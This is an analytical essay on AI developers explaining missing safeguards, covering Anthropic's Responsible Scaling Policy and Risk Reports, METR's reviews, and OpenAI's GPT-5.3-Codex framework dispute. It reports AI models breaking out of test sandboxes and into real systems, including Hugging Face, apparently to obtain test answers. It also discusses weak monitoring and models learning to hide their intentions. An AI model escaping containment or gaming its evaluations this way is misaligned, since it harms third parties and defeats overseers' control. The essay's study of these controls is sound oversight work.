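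There are good reasons to doubt that these predictions carry over in full. The clinicians in the trial made a small decision many times, and complying took little effort beyond, perhaps, an argument with the patient. A company makes a few expensive decisions, and its lawyers read the explanation first. Suppose that writing the rationale takes $50,000 of staff time. If the developer bears a tenth of the damage from an attack, as before, that expense means it would install the monitor for a risk reduction of 1.99 percentage points instead of 2. The effort of writing a report will therefore hardly deter a company from omitting the monitor, even if having to type a sentence deterred some clinicians, as it may have.

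Shame may also affect companies and clinicians differently. A clinician signs the note personally, while a company can spread responsibility over a committee. But a company's explanation may be public. British companies tend to comply with governance codes to avoid explaining why they haven't, which suggests that publicity can have a large effect.

*Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that the effects of accountability differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountability could lead managers to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. In an AI company, those people might be executives waiting for a release. The experiment was a simulation, and it tested individuals rather than the decisions of a whole company.

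### The missing experiment on AI developers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether writing down reasons changes what AI developers do. Among the closest work, *Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned students to accept or reject an AI system's writing suggestions either with or without justifying each decision, but the students were users of AI rather than developers. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) reports what designers and developers think about accountability. One said they had no control over whether a system would still work in ten years. These opinions cannot show how the same people would act if they had to give reasons.

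Experiments on developers are possible. In 2020 Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 AI engineers to different conditions, some with reminders about bias, and compared the algorithms they wrote. A company could require written reasons for a random half of its routine safety decisions, such as whether an AI agent needs human approval before using a new tool. Reviewers who did not know which decisions required written reasons could then judge the results.

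Decisions about whole models are too rare to test experimentally whether writing down reasons changes them. Researchers would need about 200 independent decisions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the final gap in the antibiotic trial (13.1% versus 5.2%). The few frontier developers make far fewer major releases than that, and their decisions are not independent because they watch one another closely.

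## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its explained gaps

No experiment shows whether a duty to give reasons changes what AI developers do, but Anthropic's record offers some clues. The company, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, it was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy committed Anthropic to adding stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising the most demanding safeguards unconditionally and instead promised to report how its own safeguards compared with them.

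### Fixed safeguards, 2023 to 2025

Early versions of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards, and it promised to pause development and release if it could not do so in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

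At first, Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold by running tests it had specified in advance. This was a danger trigger, meaning that the existing safeguards were considered enough unless the tests found something alarming.

According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced the fixed tests in October 2024 and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to act as if the model had crossed it.

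The change mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, such as biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability, but it could not rule it out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI has since reasoned similarly about cyberattacks.

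Some ASL-3 safeguards aim to stop misuse. They include AI classifiers that check users' prompts and the main model's answers for dangerous content, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks, the tricks that get around such checks. Others make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without any safeguards.

### Why "cannot rule out" reverses the burden

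Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The company can omit safeguards if it owes them only once someone has shown that a crossing is more likely than not. If it needs to be 95% sure that the model has not crossed before omitting them, it has to add them. The two rules give different answers whenever the estimated chance is between 5% and 50%, and weak tests will often produce estimates in that range.

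The reversal also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, because it can avoid the safeguards only by ruling out danger.

However, Anthropic never defined "rule out" numerically, and it decided for itself whether it had met that standard. It could also change what the safeguards had to cover. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill or access. Until then, the only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

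Anthropic explained why it left out this protection. It argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees were capable of the theft anyway. This rationale is fairly good because it is specific and an outside expert could dispute it. But Anthropic, unlike British listed companies, could rewrite the code it was expected to follow. It gave its reasons in an amendment to the standard, so it had no departure left to justify by the time Opus 4 came out.

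Anthropic was less strict about the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on that judgment. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

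Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old rules had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so had expensive consequences. Placing the burden of justification on the developer does not remove this incentive if the developer also decides whether it has met that burden.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic has amended it four times since. As of December 2, the latest version was 3.4, which took effect on July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

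The new policy centers on a table whose four rows cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, AI that automates research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (AI that acts against its developers' intentions where it could do great damage). Each row sets out a capability threshold, the safeguards Anthropic plans to have regardless of what other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

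Most of the recommendations ask a developer to make "a strong argument" that its models will not lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make these arguments and whether they are good enough, which would be a safety-case gate. The company has accepted something closer to a comply-or-explain rule for itself, and it gives its explanations in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months.

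In each report, Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It also has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds and, "as relevant", whether it is meeting the recommended standards.

The reports also describe Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company must then either keep to that description or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report, so a safeguard could lapse for months before the public heard about it. Anthropic says it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, which is weaker than promising that they won't.

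The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted version. The Trust can request an outside review. Otherwise, a review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that the public could not meaningfully assess it. Even then, the reviewer can criticize Anthropic's reasons but cannot reject them.

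### One row of the table

The row on new types of chemical and biological weapons shows how far a plan can fall short of a recommendation.

| | New types of chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A model that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit |
| Recommended for the industry | A strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
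| Promised by Anthropic | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses of the model, and policy advice to governments on the most worrying threats |
| Explained in Risk Reports | Whether a model has crossed the threshold, whether Anthropic meets the recommended standard, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it |

Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale of security levels would protect a model's weights against theft by a state. If Anthropic's next model crossed the threshold while the company still had only ASL-3 security, Anthropic would be keeping its promise in this row, and could release the model if it judged that the benefits justified the risk. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommended standard in two of the other rows, but makes no such prediction for this one.

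Anthropic would have to disclose in its next Risk Report that it was below the recommended standard. But it has not promised to explain why it lacks Level 4 security. It could leave out what that security would cost, when it might be ready, and which attacks the existing measures would miss, as long as it justified the overall risk. British listed companies must explain each departure from a provision, so in this respect they owe a fuller explanation than Anthropic does.

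Whether Anthropic must disclose the gap also depends on how the threshold is defined. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed it to models that can replace scarce experts, to track the threat more closely. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no other. A model that helped attackers in another way might not cross the threshold, and Anthropic would then have no gap to report.

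### Pointing to other developers

Anthropic's main reason for the new structure is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to add safeguards and the others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

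The case against Anthropic pausing alone requires a less careful rival's risk to rise by more than the risk Anthropic removes, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. To use invented numbers, suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and the rival's add 3, for a total of 4. If Anthropic pauses and the rival uses the extra customers to grow until its models add 3.5 points, the total falls to 3.5 and the pause was worthwhile. If the rival's models grow to add 4.5 points, the pause made things worse.

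Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. A developer argues that its own systems pose relatively little risk, given the existing risks from other developers' systems. The danger is that every developer can use the argument at once. Five companies with similar models could each show that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the risk, even though the five models together posed a risk that none of the companies could justify.

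The policy has some protection against this. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, the Risk Report has to cover four more topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
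- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This increases the burden of justification, because people other than the chief executive must find the reasons persuasive, but both bodies are still part of the company's own governance.

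Anthropic also kept a conditional promise to delay development and release. If it has a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one like it, Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

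When the evidence is unclear, neither promise obliges Anthropic to wait. In May 2025 the company added safeguards because it could not rule out danger, but under these promises someone has to establish that the conditions for a delay exist. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal in how Anthropic chooses safeguards. The company used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

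### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that he stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, is not currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. In the public discussion that followed, he said he had always expected the first version to change fundamentally, and that such policies were supposed to lead to regulation rather than make one company stop on its own.

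Critics replied that many people, including some Anthropic employees, had understood the promise as binding. Some had relied on it when choosing jobs. The critics argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes.

The old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they fault the company for not correcting the impression that it was obliged to.

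They disliked version 3 at first, mainly because it made the release of dangerously risky models more likely, but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, though they noted that the company still largely grades its own work. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports.

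Being honest about an unreliable promise has some value, but it does not replace the old default, under which a missing safeguard at least put Anthropic visibly in breach unless it invoked the exception. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and defended releasing the model anyway, this would cause much less alarm than a pause.

Since then, Anthropic has been more cautious than its rules require. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom is useful, but outsiders could not have relied on the pause and cannot prevent Anthropic from ending it.

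Anthropic has also answered one objection, from Williams and Freund, that it should push harder for regulation if collective action is the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

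### METR's review of the reasons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has become the most important outside reviewer of Anthropic's explanations. The two organizations did a trial run of the process in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and published METR's assessment alongside their own.

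Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 was far more ambitious, running to 186 pages and covering the company's models as of July 15, including one more capable than any it had released. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It argues that models probably cannot do much harm in secret, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. These claims are not independent. As thezvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models could hide what they were doing.

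Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or training methods. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

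Anthropic's recommendations for this row of the table allow a developer to rely heavily on its models' limited abilities while the risk is only plausible. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Anthropic meeting its own standard for now. But as its models become more capable, this argument will weaken and Anthropic will have to rely on its monitoring.

The unredacted report contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards. Companies often have good reasons to withhold security details, but here the redactions also made the explanation look better than it was.

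METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR expected different terms for later reviews.

Better access will not solve everything. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues that companies do not yet make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. A reviewer can therefore find an argument weak without being able to show that its conclusion is wrong, which is roughly what METR did.

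In May 2025, Anthropic added new safeguards simply because it had not ruled out a danger. In the misalignment row of version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promises to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards when an outside reviewer finds that it has not ruled out misalignment.

### Whether gaps were corrected

The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest case in which the policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic counts forcing difficult work among the policy's past successes, and Karnofsky's account of the effort involved suggests that the safeguards might have come later without a deadline. But the policy had this effect because it required safeguards by default, not because it required Anthropic to explain their absence.

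When Anthropic has explained its shortfalls, it has sometimes changed the rule instead of the practice. In October 2024 it disclosed four shortfalls from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had replaced some of the tests listed in the policy, and it rewrote the relevant clause, which was ambiguous. It had not designed its tests in one area to show that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing power, and it amended the policy to say that such predictions were not yet possible. Only the fourth shortfall led mainly to a change in practice. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the company began to track such omissions.

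Some of these changes were sensible, since a rushed test every three months may be worse than a careful one every six. Anthropic itself also judged all four shortfalls to be minor. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed a rule because it was badly written or because it had become inconvenient.

METR's reviews have led to corrections in Anthropic's documents. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that even with the planned changes, the report did not adequately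 support its conclusion.

The August report disclosed more serious gaps. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, the company revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers were among the safeguards Anthropic had promised to maintain. The duty to report deviations led Anthropic to disclose the gap, but not while it lasted, because a company cannot explain an omission it doesn't know about.

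thezvi lists several other lapses from the same report. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, which is close to the missing monitor in the opening example. In another, Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. He found some of this alarming but thought better of the company for revealing it. That reaction matters, because a developer that suffers for every admission will make fewer of them.

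Preparing for an outside review also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts it had to show METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had overlooked. METR had not criticized the first search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

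Public goals may have helped too. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements that the company does not treat as binding. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had set the goal itself and already had a technical plan, so it might have done the work without announcing the goal.

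The next test concerns AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If Anthropic had to rule out a crossing, a plausible one would be enough for the threshold to count as met. Under version 3.4, however, the automated-research threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it has been. Two weeks after METR's review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The timing alone does not show that the review was the reason.

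## OpenAI and the safeguards left out for GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic has amended its policy to deal with some of its shortfalls, while OpenAI dealt with one in February 2026 by reinterpreting its policy. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. The model's cybersecurity rating appeared to require safeguards against the model itself when OpenAI's staff used it on a large scale. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring was not good enough to meet such a requirement, but argued that it did not apply. Five months later, other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

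### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, which might do harm without anyone asking it to. The entry for High cybersecurity capability calls for both.

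| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| Risk from attackers | More numerous and more automated attacks |
| Risk from the model itself | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks |
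| Required safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse for external release, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can access.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on where the words "in conjunction with" appear. They qualify the description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards has no such condition. On a plain reading, OpenAI was required to have safeguards against misalignment for any model with High cybersecurity capability that it used widely in-house.

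A separate entry on long-range autonomy gives some support to OpenAI's narrower reading. As a "potential response", it lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High or Critical in any area, which suggests that OpenAI saw autonomy as the source of the danger. But if the safeguards always depended on autonomy, the requirement in the cybersecurity entry would add little. The High entries for biological weapons and AI research contain no similar requirement, so OpenAI seems to have wanted special treatment for models that are good at hacking.

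An appendix lists claims OpenAI could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. It could argue that the model cannot act autonomously, has good values, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need. At least one of these claims has to cover each plausible route to severe harm. The appendix suggests supporting the autonomy claim with evaluations showing that the model cannot act alone in the way OpenAI fears. If OpenAI had those evaluations, it could satisfy the requirement without building a better monitor.

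The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews such arguments and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### The reasons OpenAI published

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model on February 5, explains the rating. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In the most realistic one, which simulates attacks on a whole network, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI did not consider such results enough to prove High capability, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack. It still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

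For outside users, OpenAI then applied the safeguards this rating called for. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the part of the monitor that judges whether a conversation is dangerous.

Section 5.2.1.5 of the card covers OpenAI's internal use of the model. The company had begun monitoring internal use five months earlier, but only asynchronously, checking a model's actions after they happened. OpenAI conceded that this did not prevent harm or protect other safeguards from the model well enough for the safeguards report described in the framework. It did think the monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency toward misalignment.

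OpenAI also had no evidence yet that the model had long-range autonomy. But it acknowledged that it lacked robust evaluations of this ability and had not settled on a threshold for it. It relied instead on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line.

In a note at the end of the section, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that all internal use of such models required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

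OpenAI's explanation for leaving out the safeguards is above average by the FRC's standards for British companies. OpenAI identified the weakness in its monitoring and described what it was doing about it, where many companies would have published a stock phrase. But it did not give a date for finishing the work or specify what result on the proxies would have counted as autonomy. It also published the explanation at release, too late for anyone outside the company to object beforehand.

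### Uncertainty about hacking and about autonomy

OpenAI did not know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed the model did. But it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no reliable way to tell.

The second assumption shifted the burden of justification. Under the appendix, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy if it wanted to rely on that claim, whereas under the note it owed no misalignment safeguards until someone showed that the model had autonomy. British safety law similarly requires prosecutors to prove the risk and the employer to justify the missing precaution. In effect, OpenAI began treating autonomy as part of the risk that others must prove, rather than as something it had to rule out to justify omitting safeguards.

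There is a reasonable case for making the safeguards depend on autonomy. A model that can find software flaws but soon stops to ask for help is much less able to sabotage its developer than one that can work alone for days. A model is also less likely to have both High cybersecurity capability and such autonomy than to have either one, so OpenAI might have been able to rule out the combination even though it could not rule out High cybersecurity capability.

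To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that the model has High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI omits a safeguard only if it is at least 95% sure that the model doesn't have both that capability and long-range autonomy. If a model with the capability has a 10% chance of also having the autonomy, the chance of both is 4%, and OpenAI may leave the safeguard out. At 50%, the chance of both is 20%, and OpenAI has to add it. The cutoff is 12.5%. OpenAI could not have known whether the chance of autonomy was above or below such a cutoff without a better way of measuring autonomy.

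The evidence OpenAI did have was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the network-attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier models, though only in short exercises that explicitly told it to sabotage. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo warned that such gains could reduce confidence in arguments of that kind.

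On the other side, the security company Irregular gave the model a set of attacks that required planning over many stages, and the model completed none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. In a later post about a more persistent model, OpenAI said that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox.

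OpenAI had just applied a "cannot rule out" standard to cybersecurity, and on this evidence it could hardly have ruled out long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex either, although the model may well have lacked it.

### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. Such a failure could be illegal under SB 53, a California law that had required large AI developers to follow their published frameworks since January. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

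The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deploying the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group thought that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

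OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but agreed that the wording was ambiguous and said the note in the system card was meant to clarify it. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on the proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was working on better evaluations.

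The reply filled one gap in the published rationale by naming the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI's leadership appoints that group, so its agreement is not an independent check. And a model that did not demonstrate an ability may still have it. Under its own framework, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may bring out more ability in the same model.

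Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Calvin's point about timing seems right on either reading. OpenAI could have amended the framework a week earlier and explained why, as Anthropic did with its security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4. The amendment would still have been convenient, but readers could have judged it as a change of policy. OpenAI instead presented the narrower rule as what it had always meant, which avoided having to justify a change.

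In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on how its practices fit California and EU law. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released, but they apply to its internal use of models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This gives the company some room to decide which internal uses its legal commitments cover.

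### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that it could test their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

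In July, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased system. OpenAI published a report in August, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never planned to release, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

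Johnston saw a connection with the dispute in February, when OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity. "So where are the safeguards now?" he asked.

The incident does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not involved. The models involved were newer, with five more months of development. The incident also occurred during a test with reduced safeguards, whereas the disputed requirement concerned large-scale internal use. Even if OpenAI had built the missing safeguards in February, it might not have applied them to this test.

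The incident shows how quickly the February rationale could go out of date. OpenAI had justified omitting safeguards on the grounds that its model lacked an ability that the company could not measure well. Within months, it had models that apparently had that ability. A rationale like this needs a new check for every model, much as US federal agencies' AI waivers do when a system changes.

The incident also showed that the danger described in the cybersecurity entry was real, since models that were good at hacking had broken out of their sandbox. It exposed a gap in the monitoring that OpenAI had cited as reassuring. Before July, the company had focused its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs, and did not monitor every training or test run in which a model used tools.

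### Training pauses and the Critical rating

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes this step and several later ones. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

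OpenAI had also widened its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the research, safety and security teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On a small scale, this requires the people who want to omit a safeguard, in this case the pause, to justify doing so.

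OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. At that rate, a developer that spends $50 million running models would spend another $10 million on monitoring, the same amount as in the earlier example. OpenAI did not mention cost when it explained the missing safeguards in February, but the cost is large enough that it could have been a factor.

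OpenAI placed separate restrictions on Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It stressed that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face incident. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor Astra wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, making it the company's first Critical model.

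OpenAI's February argument would be hard to repeat for a Critical model. To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. A model that can do either has already shown considerable autonomy.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly. Under the Critical entry, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped a large part of the work on Astra but continued the work that met its new security requirements. That may be consistent with the framework if those requirements amount to a Critical standard, but OpenAI itself judged whether they did. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In mid-August it was still preparing a new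 version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

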